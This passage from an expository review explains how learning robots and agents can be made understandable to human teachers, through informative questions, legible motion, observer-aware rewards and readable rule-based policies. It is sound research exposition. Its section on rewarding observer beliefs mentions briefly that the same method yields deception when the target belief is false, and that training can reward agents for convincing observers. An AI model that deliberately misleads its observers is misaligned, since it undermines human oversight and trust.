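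Fifteen people answered such questions about simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 about a real robot arm. In all three tasks, participants found the questions chosen for information gain significantly easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as for the person's time, and the robot stops asking when even the best remaining question has a penalty greater than its value. The penalty can also favour questions in which one property differs much more than the others, which makes it clearer what the robot is asking about.

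### Questions that also show what the robot has learned

An easy question can still mislead. Suppose a robot arm has learned to stack dishes but doesn't know how high to carry them. It gets the clearest answer about height by comparing a movement that stays low with one that stays high throughout. The high movement never reaches the stack, however, so an observer will think the robot is unsure about stacking as well. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, therefore choose the question with the highest total of two terms:

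information gain + λ × observer's belief in what the robot has actually learned

The number λ sets how much the observer's understanding counts. At λ = 0, the robot considers only its own learning.

To calculate the second term, the robot needs a model of how people interpret its questions. It first summarises what it has learned as an average and a spread for each property of the task. In the example, the distance from the stack has an average of 0 and a spread of 0, because the robot is sure about stacking. The height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. The model assumes that people expect the options in a question to have similar averages and spreads:

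match = exp(−squared distance between the question's averages and spreads and the robot's own)

Two possible questions might compare like this:

| | One movement stays low, the other stays high | One stays low, the other starts high and comes down to the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from the stack | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Heights | 0.2 and 1.0 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Average distance and height | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0 and 0.5 |
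| Spread of distance and height | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0 and 0.3 |
| Match | 0.59 | 1 |

The second question has a slightly smaller contrast in height but matches the robot's knowledge exactly. The model multiplies the matches over the last few questions, so after three questions like the first, the match falls to 0.21. As training continues, the robot has less to learn, and the second term becomes the main influence on which questions it asks. Its questions gradually become demonstrations of what it has learned.

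In an online survey, 50 people watched the robot ask questions it had chosen only to reveal what it knew, and they correctly judged which of three preferences it was unsure about. Habibian and colleagues then compared the combined method with information gain alone in two studies with a real robot arm, each with ten people. In the first study, people found the combined questions easier, more revealing and better focused, and saw no significant difference in how well the robot learned.

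The second study tested what people could do with this understanding. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who answered the combined questions noticed that it hadn't learned this and recognised the two preferences it had learned. With information gain alone, people were unsure about all three. In the other task, people could stop teaching and put the robot to work whenever they thought it was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six with the combined method, but nobody stopped before the limit of twelve with information gain alone.

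This is some of the best evidence that a change to a learning algorithm can help people judge what a learner knows, because it includes their decisions as well as their opinions. But the robot in the stopping task learned what people wanted, so a stricter test would include a robot that had learned the wrong thing, to see whether people still held it back.

### Saying what the question is about

Some of the participants didn't know which part of a question to attend to when the two movements differed in several ways. The robot can solve this by telling them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes a method in which someone first demonstrates a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot works out which properties the demonstrations taught well and which they neglected. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught properties, discards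 its conclusions about the neglected ones, and asks about those. Before asking, it tells the person what it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on that.

Twelve people tried the old and new ways of choosing questions, each with and without the explanation. The new way and the explanation each significantly improved what the robot learned, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. However, the researchers had given the robot the correct list of neglected properties. A robot that has to work out the list itself may name the wrong property, which would waste a question and mislead its teacher.

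The explanation also narrows what people express. Some participants wanted to balance all the properties themselves, or didn't know how much weight to give the one the robot named. In simulations with a single neglected property, the robot's performance peaked after a few explained questions and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how much that property mattered relative to the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes less uncertain.

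Language models let an agent ask such questions during everyday life. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the camera in a person's smart glasses and GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to ask them about their belongings. The system works out which facts a household robot would need, checks which are missing from its records, and asks about one that fits what the person is doing. For example, it might ask someone pouring coffee whose mug they are using.

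Eighteen people tidied household objects and gave a robot information in three ways: volunteering it, answering questions afterwards, or answering questions as they worked. They rated the burden of keeping track of what the robot still needed to know at 4.67 out of 7 when they volunteered information, 2.87 with questions afterwards, and 2.72 with questions during the task. Overall workload did not differ significantly. One participant said that without questions they would hardly have mentioned what an object was for or where it belonged.

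The system's questions point to real gaps because it keeps an explicit record of its knowledge. A language model that stores its lessons in its weights has no such record to check, so it could ask a sensible question about something it has already learned. Asking questions can still help such models learn. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), models that could ask for clarification learned mathematics better than models that only received solutions, although the smallest model barely improved. The teacher was also a language model, so the experiment doesn't show what a person would have learned from the questions.

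### Who controls the lesson

A learner that constantly asks questions can leave its teacher with little to decide. In the pilot, both people who understood Simon's gestures wanted a more active role. One followed every suggestion and taught all four concepts perfectly, but still added his own examples just in case. The other thought Simon's questions were inefficient. He felt an urge to "disobey" and sometimes gave in out of "pity". The two people whose robot never asked questions wished that it would, or that they could find out what it didn't understand.

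Taking control away from the teacher can also make the learner harder to follow. When Simon asked a question after every label in the later study, one person found teaching "really easy because I didn't have to think". A teacher who stops thinking about the lesson may also lose track of what the robot knows.

One option is to let the teacher decide when to hear questions. When Cakmak and colleagues had people choose between hearing questions on request and hearing them under set conditions, two thirds preferred on request. But people sometimes forgot to ask, and then the uncertainty of the robot, Simon, stayed hidden. A small light that turns on when the robot has a question would show the teacher that it is uncertain without interrupting.

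Teachers answered the largest share of Simon's questions when it asked after every label, although the researchers had expected the share to be larger when it asked fewer. One likely reason is that Simon could replace only one piece at a time, so it sometimes had to ask a question it already knew the answer to before it could ask a useful one. Teachers often ignored these extra questions, which were more common when Simon asked less often. Teachers who had led the lesson from the start may also have been reluctant to give up their own plan. Cakmak and colleagues recommend avoiding questions that teach the robot nothing and establishing early who leads.

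The best time to ask questions depends partly on the person. Of the 18 people who used the smart glasses, 11 preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred to volunteer information. Questions during the task meant people didn't have to recall what they had been doing, but some found them disruptive. Hu and colleagues conclude that people need a say in when they engage, so a system like this should let them postpone a question.

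### When to use questions, and what silence means

Questions work best when the teacher knows the answers and the learner is unsure about a few properties that people can name, such as height or colour. They suit the cleaning robot less well because its table has no entry for vases in general. It could ask only about one move on one square at a time, and its owner would soon tire of answering. A designer would first have to give it a way to represent vases as a group. Bystanders haven't agreed to teach anything, so a robot should not rely on them for answers.

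People also draw conclusions when the questions stop. One user of the smart glasses couldn't tell whether the system had left something out because it didn't matter or because the system had missed it. In the pilot, the teacher who had followed all of Simon's suggestions was "skeptical" when it stopped asking, and tested it repeatedly.

His caution was reasonable, because a learner can run out of questions while it is still wrong. Suppose the teacher means "red or yellow", which the robot from the first example cannot represent because its hypotheses only combine properties with "and". The teacher says yes to a small red circle. The robot then asks about a small yellow circle and a large red circle, and the teacher says yes to both. The only hypothesis that fits all three labels is "circle", so the robot stops asking, certain of the wrong answer. Before it stops, it should state its conclusion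 and show a few new examples, including one that the conclusion rules out. If it said "I think it means any circle, so this red square doesn't count", the teacher would spot the mistake.

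## Changing the behaviour so that it shows its purpose

A robot asks questions only occasionally, but its teacher can watch it act all the time. A designer can make those ordinary actions easier to read by changing the training objective to reward the agent when an action makes its goal obvious. The designer can also change the learning rule, which governs how the agent explores and responds to feedback. Most of the mathematics concerns the objective and assumes an agent that already knows how to reach its goal, but changes to the learning rule can help from the start of training.

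### How an observer guesses the goal

Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. An observer will then favour the goal for which the robot has wasted the least effort so far:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour for that goal)

detour = cost of the path so far + lowest cost from here to the goal − lowest cost from the start to the goal

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. A path is legible if the probability of the true goal rises early, so its score is an average that gives more weight to early moves:

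legibility = sum of [(T − t) × P(true goal after move t)] / sum of (T − t)

Here T is the number of moves in the whole path. For a robot arm, which moves continuously, the sums become integrals over time.

Suppose the cleaning robot starts at S in a room with two long shelves, marked #. There is dirt at A and B. The robot is heading for A, but its owner thinks it is equally likely to be heading for B. Each move carries a penalty of 1.

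```
.  A  .  B  .
.  #  .  #  .
.  #  .  #  .
.  #  .  #  .
.  .  S  .  .
```

The shortest path to A goes four squares up the middle aisle and one to the left. A longer one goes two squares left, four up the outer aisle and one to the right. The owner's probability for A develops like this:

| Path | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 | Move 7 | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
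| Middle aisle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | – | – | 0.50 |
| Outer aisle | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The middle aisle is the shortest route to either patch, so the owner can't tell which one the robot is heading for until the last move. On the longer path, the robot has made two moves when it reaches the bottom left corner. It needs five more to reach A, for a total of seven, which is a detour of 2 compared with the five-move route up the middle aisle. It would need seven more to reach B, a detour of 4. The probability that it is heading for A is exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)) = 0.88. One step to the left would not show which patch it is heading for, because it could turn back and reach either with the same detour.

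The owner can thus tell where the robot is going after two moves instead of five, but the robot's route is two moves longer. If the dirt is worth 0.5 points and the discount is 0.95, its discounted value at the start falls by about 10 per cent, from 0.41 to 0.37. That loss is reasonable if the owner might want to stop the robot, but not if nobody is at home.

A legible path is sometimes no longer than a less legible one. Without the shelves, the robot could step left first and then go straight up. This also takes five moves, and the probability of A would reach 0.88 after the first.

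### Detours that look like faults

The formula compares the possible goals only with one another. Detours of 20 for A and 22 for B also give a probability of 0.88, but anyone who saw a robot waste 20 moves would think it was broken.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a robot's movement could depart from what an observer would expect. In tests with novice users, legibility increased significantly within this limit. Beyond it, the movement became confusing, and people were significantly less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

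The right amount of exaggeration also depends on the scene, since a robot with only one object in reach has nothing to clarify. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and for requiring someone to set the strength of the effect by hand.

### Adding legibility to the reward

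A reinforcement learner chooses one action at a time, so it needs a score for each action instead of a whole path. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, calculate one from Q-values. Their method needs the optimal Q-values for every goal the observer might have in mind, including those the agent isn't pursuing. The agent then earns a reward for each action according to how strongly it points to the true goal:

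legible reward = exp(β × Q-value for the true goal) / sum over all goals of exp(β × Q-value for that goal)

β sets how strictly the observer expects the agent to choose the best action, as in the calculation behind the robot's glances at bins. If β = 1 and each Q-value is minus the number of moves still needed, a step up the middle aisle in the room with the shelves gets 0.50 and a step up the outer aisle gets 0.88. The method also works when actions sometimes fail, a case the original formula for arm movements did not cover.

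Faria and colleagues found that their method had advantages over earlier ones in several simulated scenarios. They also had people watch a mobile robot act legibly and infer its goal. Before relying on the method, a designer should compare how well people guess the goal with and without the extra reward, and measure how much task reward the agent loses.

A designer who combines this reward with the ordinary one must also avoid paying the agent to dawdle. If every legible move earns a bonus, a robot could go up and down the outer aisle forever and collect 0.88 each time. Subtracting 1 turns the bonus into a penalty for being unclear:

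total reward = task reward + λ × (legible reward − 1)

Without the discount, the penalties add up to 2.12 on the middle path and 1.22 on the outer one. If the robot loses 0.1 points per move, it loses an extra 0.2 on the outer path, which is two moves longer. It therefore takes the outer path only when λ is above about 0.22. Below that, it takes the shortest path and its owner has to wait.

*Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) adds a weighted legibility term to a reinforcement learner's training. In a simple example and a task with a neural network, the agent became more legible without losing reward as long as the weight stayed moderate. This is consistent with the room without shelves, where a legible route is as short as any other, but in some rooms the agent would lose reward by being legible. The method also suits agents whose task never ends, such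 as a patrolling robot, because it compares regions where the agent earns reward instead of final destinations.

### Rewarding what the observer believes

Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, go further and let the reward depend directly on the observer's belief. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning task in terms of states, actions, their results and rewards. They add a list of things the observer might believe about the agent and a rule for updating those beliefs after each action. The designer then chooses which beliefs to reward.

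Rewarding an agent for an observer's belief in its true goal makes its behaviour legible. In a simulated maze, an agent rewarded this way went south to show that it wasn't heading for the other goal. Penalising the agent when the observer suspects it of acting at random makes it head more directly for its goal. With both the reward and the penalty, the agent took a smaller detour. The penalty discourages a detour of twenty wasted moves, because random action would be the observer's best explanation for them.

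The list can include abilities as well as goals. In another simulation, the observer doesn't know whether the agent can handle an unusually shaped block. If the agent is rewarded for showing that it can, it will first pick up the block and put it down again. Without the penalty for looking random, it may do this over and over. A simulated car immediately brakes to a stop to show a pedestrian that it has noticed them, which is clear but slow.

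Miura and Zilberstein rewarded the agent for keeping the observer's belief close to a chosen target. The reward is zero at best and negative otherwise, so the agent can't gain reward by taking longer. But the designer has to choose a true target, because the same method produces deception when the target is a false goal. Some training also rewards agents for convincing their audience, even though nobody intended it.

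The calculations are demanding because the best action depends on everything the observer has seen so far. Miura and Zilberstein prove that finding the best behaviour is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the work is likely to grow exponentially with the length of the task. Their exact method failed to solve some small problems within an hour. An approximate method based on repeated simulation made the behaviour easier to interpret in every problem but one, where the ordinary policy was already the best possible. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) later added approximate methods with guarantees.

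The 2021 framework was not tested on people. *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura, Cohen and Zilberstein, 2021) reports initial evidence that people interpret legible behaviour better when actions have uncertain results.

### Learning the observer model from examples

All these methods rely on an observer model, a formula for what a person will conclude from an action. Researchers usually write this formula themselves and assume that people expect efficient behaviour. Real observers may expect something else, like the participants who thought the cleaning robot worked through the room in quadrants.

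Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, learn the model from labelled movements:

1. Generate many paths, including inefficient ones.
2. Show each path to people and record how often they guess each goal.
3. Have a neural network score how well each point on the path fits a given goal, and add up the scores along the path.
4. Turn the totals for all the goals into probabilities, and adjust the network until they match how often people chose each goal.

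The network processes one goal at a time, so it can handle scenes with more or fewer goals than it has seen. The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm reaching for cubes. They skipped the second step and took their labels from four existing formulas, including the one by Dragan and colleagues. The network reproduced these labels with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar scenes. It needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80 per cent, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many for people to label. The network can therefore learn any of these formulas, but the results don't show that it predicts people better than the formulas do.

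One model may also not fit everyone in the room. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, found that paths designed for one observer were harder for others to interpret. A person's field of view mattered more than where they stood relative to the intended observer. A designer may therefore have to favour either the teacher or a bystander, or look for a path that is moderately clear to both.

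### When there is no goal to show yet

An untrained agent can't use most of these methods. Suppose the cleaning robot keeps one table of Q-values for each dirt patch, and both tables contain only zeros. The legible reward is then exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(0)) = 0.5 for every action, so it gives the robot no reason to choose one over another. After the robot's first success at patch A, one entry rises to 0.1 and the reward for that move rises to 0.52. But the owner can see the whole room and has judged the robot's route by the real distances all along, so the owner knows far more about the room than the robot's calculations assume.

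The tests reflect this limitation:

| Work | What the agent already had | How the researchers tested legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa | A known goal and a way to plan movements | Novice users |
| Faria and colleagues | Optimal Q-values for every goal | Simulation and a user study |
| Miura and Zilberstein | Optimal Q-values for every possibility | Simulation |
| Persiani and Hellström | Alternative policies for the observer to compare | Simulation |
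| Wallkötter and colleagues | Simulated paths to known goals | Comparison with existing formulas |

Some methods make behaviour legible while the agent learns. Wallkötter and colleagues describe work by Busch and colleagues in which a robot improved its movements using rewards based on people's guesses about its goal. This method needs no observer model, but the robot learns how to move towards a goal it already has. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) mentions a method by Liu and colleagues that learns a legible policy directly from interaction with the environment but assumes that all the agents act legibly. Neither shows that a layperson can follow an agent that is still discovering its goal.

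A designer can adapt the reward to this early period, for example by starting λ at zero and raising it as the Q-values settle. Q-learning also lets the robot update its tables for all the goals from the same move, so it needn't practise each goal separately. But a half-trained robot that heads straight for the dirt will look more competent than it is. Since Miura and Zilberstein's method can reward any belief, the designer could set the target belief to match the robot's measured success rate. If the robot cleans the patch in three runs out of ten, its behaviour should leave the observer about 30 per cent sure that it can.

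A robot can also show a goal it is still unsure of. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person steer while working out what the person wants. The robot estimates how likely a person would be to take an action if they were pursuing the goal it currently infers. It compares this with how likely they would be to take the same action if they were pursuing the goal most easily confused with that one. Its movements can therefore show what it believes and how sure it is, and they change when its belief changes. The robot still needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them.

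If the observer already knows the goal, the agent can make its next steps easy to guess instead. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) search for plans whose first few actions reveal the rest. A cleaning robot might start with the patch in the corner so that its owner can predict the order in which it will clean the others. This also requires a plan that works, so the robot can't do it until it can complete its task.

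### Undoing an action that the teacher punished

An agent without a goal can still react to its teacher in a way that makes sense. An ordinary Q-learner responds to criticism by lowering one number, which the teacher can't see. Thomaz changed the algorithm of Sophie, the kitchen robot, so that she also undoes the criticised action when possible. If the last reward was below −0.25 and the last action has an opposite, Sophie carries out the opposite. Otherwise, she chooses her next action as before. The teacher can then reward the new action, and Sophie learns from it as usual.

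Sophie can step back after moving and put down an object she has picked up, but she can't undo using an object. If the teacher punishes her for picking up the flour, she puts it back straight away. People seem to expect this kind of response, since the teachers in Chuang and colleagues' study did best with learners that reacted strongly to the latest reward.

Thomaz compared the two versions online with 97 players:

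| Measure (averages) | Ordinary Q-learning | With undo | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | 13% | 0.01 |
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | 37% | < 0.001 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.4 | 3.87 | 40% | < 0.001 |
| Actions before the first success | 208.86 | 164.93 | 21% | 0.01 |
| Actions in the whole training | 255.68 | 224.2 | 12% | 0.095 |

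Thomaz again used one-tailed tests, but the first four differences would also be significant in two-tailed tests. The drop in failures matters most for real robots, which can break things when they fail. The players were also laypeople who taught the agent as it learned, unlike the observers in most tests of legible movement.

The figures measure how well Sophie learned, so they don't establish whether her teachers understood her better. Undoing a mistake takes her back to a safer state even if the teacher isn't looking, and this alone could explain why she failed less often. To find out, a designer could train both versions with a simulated teacher that follows a fixed rule. If undoing improves her learning more with human teachers than with the simulated one, the people are probably also teaching better because they can see their criticism take effect.

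The rule has a weakness because the algorithm treats a reversal like any other action. If the teacher praises Sophie for putting the flour back, the value of that action goes up, and she may pick the flour up again just to put it back. If the teacher punishes her a second time, she undoes the reversal by picking the flour up again. The designer could prevent both problems by having Sophie ignore feedback on reversals or ask the teacher what was wrong.

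Leonardo, the robot with the expressive face, responds to criticism differently. After attempting a task, it leans forward with its ears up and waits for feedback. If the teacher says "Not quite", Leonardo stays where it is and lets the teacher lead it through the remaining steps, then stores the completed task as a new example. This works when the attempt was incomplete, whereas undoing works when the last step was wrong. Thomaz expects a learner will need both.

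### Exploration that people can follow

Undoing changes what happens after a mistake, but the agent still chooses many of its actions at random. Observers can mistake this exploration for a failure to learn. Thomaz argues that ordinary people can guide a learner only if they can understand its exploration, and expects exploration that looks more sensible to help. When players could direct Sophie's attention to objects, the agent spent less time in irrelevant states and failed less often. This suggests that more orderly exploration helps the agent learn, but Thomaz did not measure whether players found it easier to follow.

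In another version of Leonardo's software, three drives, for novelty, mastery and activity, determine whether the robot investigates something new, practises a task it knows or tries things out. In a ten-minute extract from one session, the robot practised for a while, then explored and learned about new situations, then practised more. An observer could name such periods more easily than a single random move in the middle of a familiar route. Thomaz also proposes a behaviour between exploring and practising, in which the robot slightly alters a task it knows to find out where the task still works.

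The cleaning robot could explore in a more orderly way while still using Q-learning. The correction to its table uses the best next Q-value, whatever the robot does next, so a designer can rearrange the exploratory moves, provided that the robot keeps trying every move in every state.

The robot could make its random choices in separate runs. On a 14-move route, it makes about 14 random choices in ten runs, scattered over most of the runs. If it instead made seven in each of two runs and marked those runs with a light, the other eight would show only its current policy. But a robot that makes so many random moves in one run soon strays from its usual route, so it learns less about small improvements near the end of the route.

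The robot could also replace random choices with the move it has tried least often in its current state. It would then appear, correctly, to be filling in gaps in its experience. However, people may mistake this orderly exploration for competence. Before adopting either change, a designer should show people recordings of the old and new versions, ask at several points whether the robot is exploring or making the move it currently rates highest, and check their answers against the robot's log.

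## Learning rules and programs that people can read

Observers have to infer a robot's policy from its movements, even when it moves clearly. Designers can instead have the agent store what it learns in a form that people can read, such as a few if-then rules, a small program or a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an action). Observers can then read the policy at each checkpoint and see what has changed since the last one.

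A readable policy has to be short and written in words that the observer knows. Anyone can open the cleaning robot's table, but few owners could work out a route from its 1,024 Q-values.

### Learning the rules directly or copying them

An agent can learn readable rules directly. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes MIGO, a program that learns noughts and crosses by playing against a perfect opponent and stores its strategy as logical rules. A related program, MIPlain, learned that a player can force a win by making a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The program uses these rules to choose its moves, so anyone who reads them is reading its actual policy.

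Alternatively, the agent can learn with a neural network or another opaque method, and a second program can fit a readable copy to its behaviour. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained neural networks to play video games, recorded their situations and actions over 1,000 runs of each game, and fitted decision trees to the records. The copy doesn't control the agent, so it can mispredict the agent's actions. The usual measure of how well the two match is fidelity, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as the percentage of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action.

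A copy with high fidelity can still make errors on many routes. If it matches the cleaning robot's moves 95 per cent of the time and its errors fall at random, it will be wrong at least once on about half of all fourteen-move routes. Fidelity can also be high because there is little to copy. One of Qian and colleagues' agents took the same action throughout its recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man, so a copy with a single rule would match it perfectly.

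If a readable copy replaces the original program, it explains the robot's behaviour exactly, but it also has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training copies on simple control tasks and simulated robots. Copies did better when they attempted the task themselves and the original supplied the correct action in each situation than when they learned only from the original's own runs. If even the best copy performs badly, the designer has to choose between keeping the original with only an approximate explanation and accepting worse performance from the copy.

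Neither route helps if the rules use terms that nobody understands. Qian and colleagues' trees for video games test 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. A layperson could follow the branches without knowing what any of the numbers meant.

### The cleaning robot at two checkpoints

Suppose the cleaning robot starts in the south-west corner of the room, the exit is in the north-east corner, and one of the dirt patches is by the sofa in the north-west corner. At each checkpoint, a program looks up the moves that the robot's table rates highest and summarises them as rules:

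| Checkpoint | Where the robot is | Condition | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 40 | On the last three squares before the exit, along the north wall | None | East |
| | Anywhere else | None | No preference |
| After run 200 | Along the west wall | The sofa patch is dirty | North |
| | Along the north wall | The sofa patch is clean | East |

The display could show the owner the difference in one sentence: "The robot used to find the exit only when it was almost there, but now it cleans the patch by the sofa first and then leaves."

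The rules mention only the robot's actual inputs, which are its position and its cleaning record. "Go to the nearest dirt" might describe the same moves, but it would suggest that the robot can see dirt, so the owner might expect it to find a new stain.

Neither list mentions the vases. The robot may have learned to avoid them or may never have encountered them, and the owner needs to know which before leaving it alone. A designer can keep a fixed list of such questions and look up the answers at every checkpoint. The display might then add, "It hasn't come across the vase by the door yet." It should also mention that the robot makes one move in ten at random, or the owner may think it is breaking its own rules.

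### Extracting rules throughout training

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, used readable copies to follow agents through training. Inductive logic programming is a method that searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples. The procedure has four steps, and the last three are repeated at every checkpoint:

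1. Choose a vocabulary for the features of the task and the agent's actions.
2. Record what the agent does in each situation.
3. Turn each moment into an example that lists the features of the situation, the action the agent took and the actions it did not take.
4. Have a program called ILASP find the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

In one task, two agents learned to fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. By the end of training, one agent's rules included moving forward when it was carrying nothing and a wanted shelf was at most one square to the north.

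The rules match only some of what an agent does. Veronese and colleagues measure how much with the activation rate:

activation rate of an action = times the agent took it and the rules recommended it / times the agent took it

If an agent turns left 50 times and the rules recommend a left turn on 20 of those times, the rate is 0.4. The rate doesn't fall when the rules recommend an action that the agent doesn't take. Rules that recommended every action every time would score 1, so a designer should also count wrong recommendations.

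In the warehouse, the activation rate of the full set of rules rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent. It levelled off before the reward did, which Veronese and colleagues interpret as a sign that the policy had settled first. But a steady rate shows only that the rules fit the agent's behaviour as well as before, and the behaviour may still be changing. The researchers also found that differences between agents' policies kept changing after the reward had levelled off. Even at its peak, the rate was low enough that an observer relying on the rules would often have been surprised.

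The rate rose significantly for loading a shelf but hardly changed for movements. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to capture because an agent can replace one with others, such as turning left three times instead of turning right once. A display could therefore present the loading rules as more reliable than the movement rules.

To compare two sets of rules, the researchers calculate two distances. The syntactic distance compares the conditions under which each set recommends a given action. The semantic distance compares what the two sets recommend in the same state:

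syntactic distance = 1 − (conditions in both sets / conditions in either set)

semantic distance = 1 − (actions recommended by both sets / actions recommended by either set)

Both distances range from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for nothing in common. The cleaning robot's two lists have no condition in common for moving north or east, so the syntactic distance for each of these actions is 1. On the 14-move route past the sofa, both lists recommend moving east on the last three squares, but only the later list recommends anything on the other 11, so the average semantic distance is 11/14, or 0.79. The semantic distance is a better basis for telling an owner that the robot has changed, because the wording of the rules can change when the behaviour doesn't.

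No laypeople took part in the study. Veronese and colleagues designed their measures to work without users and leave user studies to future work. Their paper also shows that such rules are easy to misread. They paraphrase one rule as telling an agent to load a wanted shelf when it is one cell directly below it, but the printed rule requires a wanted shelf at distance zero to both the east and the south.

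### Letting people correct the reasons

The best evidence that laypeople can use a readable learner comes from sorting messages. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built an email-like program that learns to tell messages about hockey from messages about baseball. It shows people the two things that determine each prediction, which are the words in the message and the sizes of the folders:

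odds of hockey = (hockey messages so far / baseball messages so far) × (how many times likelier each word is in hockey messages, multiplied together)

Suppose the folders are equally full and the only word that counts is "Canadian", which is twice as likely to appear in a hockey message. The odds are 2 to 1, so the program gives a 67 per cent probability that the message is about hockey. A user who thinks the word should count for more can drag its bar upwards. If this doubles the ratio, the probability rises to 80 per cent. Small arrows then show which predictions have become more or less certain, and an undo button reverses the change.

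Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience spent 30 minutes improving a program that sorted messages into folders, starting from only ten labelled messages. Forty of them could see and correct the program's reasons for choosing a folder, while the other 37 could only label messages with the correct folder.

| Measure (averages) | Could see and correct reasons | Could only label messages |
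|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy of the program, using selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy of the program, using all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Accuracy here is the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect program and is lowered by both wrong and missed classifications. All four differences were statistically significant. With the selected words, each action by the people who could correct reasons also improved the program about twice as much.

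The 52 per cent advantage in understanding came mostly from recognising the influence of words with no obvious link to a topic. But during the test, only the people who had seen the reasons received a sheet showing the important words. The result therefore shows that laypeople can use such an explanation, but doesn't establish that they remember how the program works without it. Most people in both groups answered none of the questions about folder size correctly, although the display included a bar chart of folder sizes.

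The program began with just ten words so that its explanation would not overwhelm people, and the last row of the table shows the drawback. When the researchers later let it use every word, the people who had only labelled messages got better results than those who could also correct the program's reasons, because they had labelled almost four times as many messages. Given the same number of actions, they never did better than the other group. A designer could offer both kinds of feedback but encourage people to keep labelling, since the option of correcting reasons seems to have distracted some people from labelling.

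### Understanding a model without noticing its mistakes

People who know the difference between hockey and baseball can recognise a misfiled message without studying why the program put it there. Mistakes are harder to notice in unfamiliar cases, and a readable model may add to the difficulty.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices, most with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features, and people saw either how it weighted them or only its prediction. For the main comparisons, the researchers chose apartments for which both models predicted the same price, so only the presentation differed.

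People who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its good predictions significantly more closely than other people followed those of the eight-feature model with hidden workings. The first two experiments included a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model clearly overpriced. People who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

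Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people made their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, it disappeared for people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms.

These models did not learn during the experiments, and pricing an apartment is different from supervising a robot, but both remedies would still be easy to try. A display could ask the owner what the robot should do beside a vase before showing the robot's rule, and it could flag situations that the robot has rarely encountered.

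### When readable rules cost too much or grow too long

A short policy may perform worse than a long one. Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 policies, including trees, formulas and small neural networks, to the behaviour of larger networks. The copies almost always matched the originals in simple control tasks, but on average they performed worse with simulated robots and video games. Trees did best in the video games, and small neural networks did best in the simple control tasks. A designer therefore has to compare several forms for each task.

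A designer can also start with a large tree and cut branches off it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that the first cuts don't reduce the reward, but that further cuts do once the tree becomes too simple. It measures readability by the number of endings in the tree and acknowledges that only user studies can show whether people understand the smaller tree.

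How large a tree can be and still be readable depends on what the observer wants to know. A tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024 endings, as many as the cleaning robot's table has entries, but each decision takes only ten questions. Kohler and colleagues therefore distinguish between tracing one decision and reading the whole policy. An owner could use such a tree to find out why the robot just turned left, but not to learn how it will behave all day.

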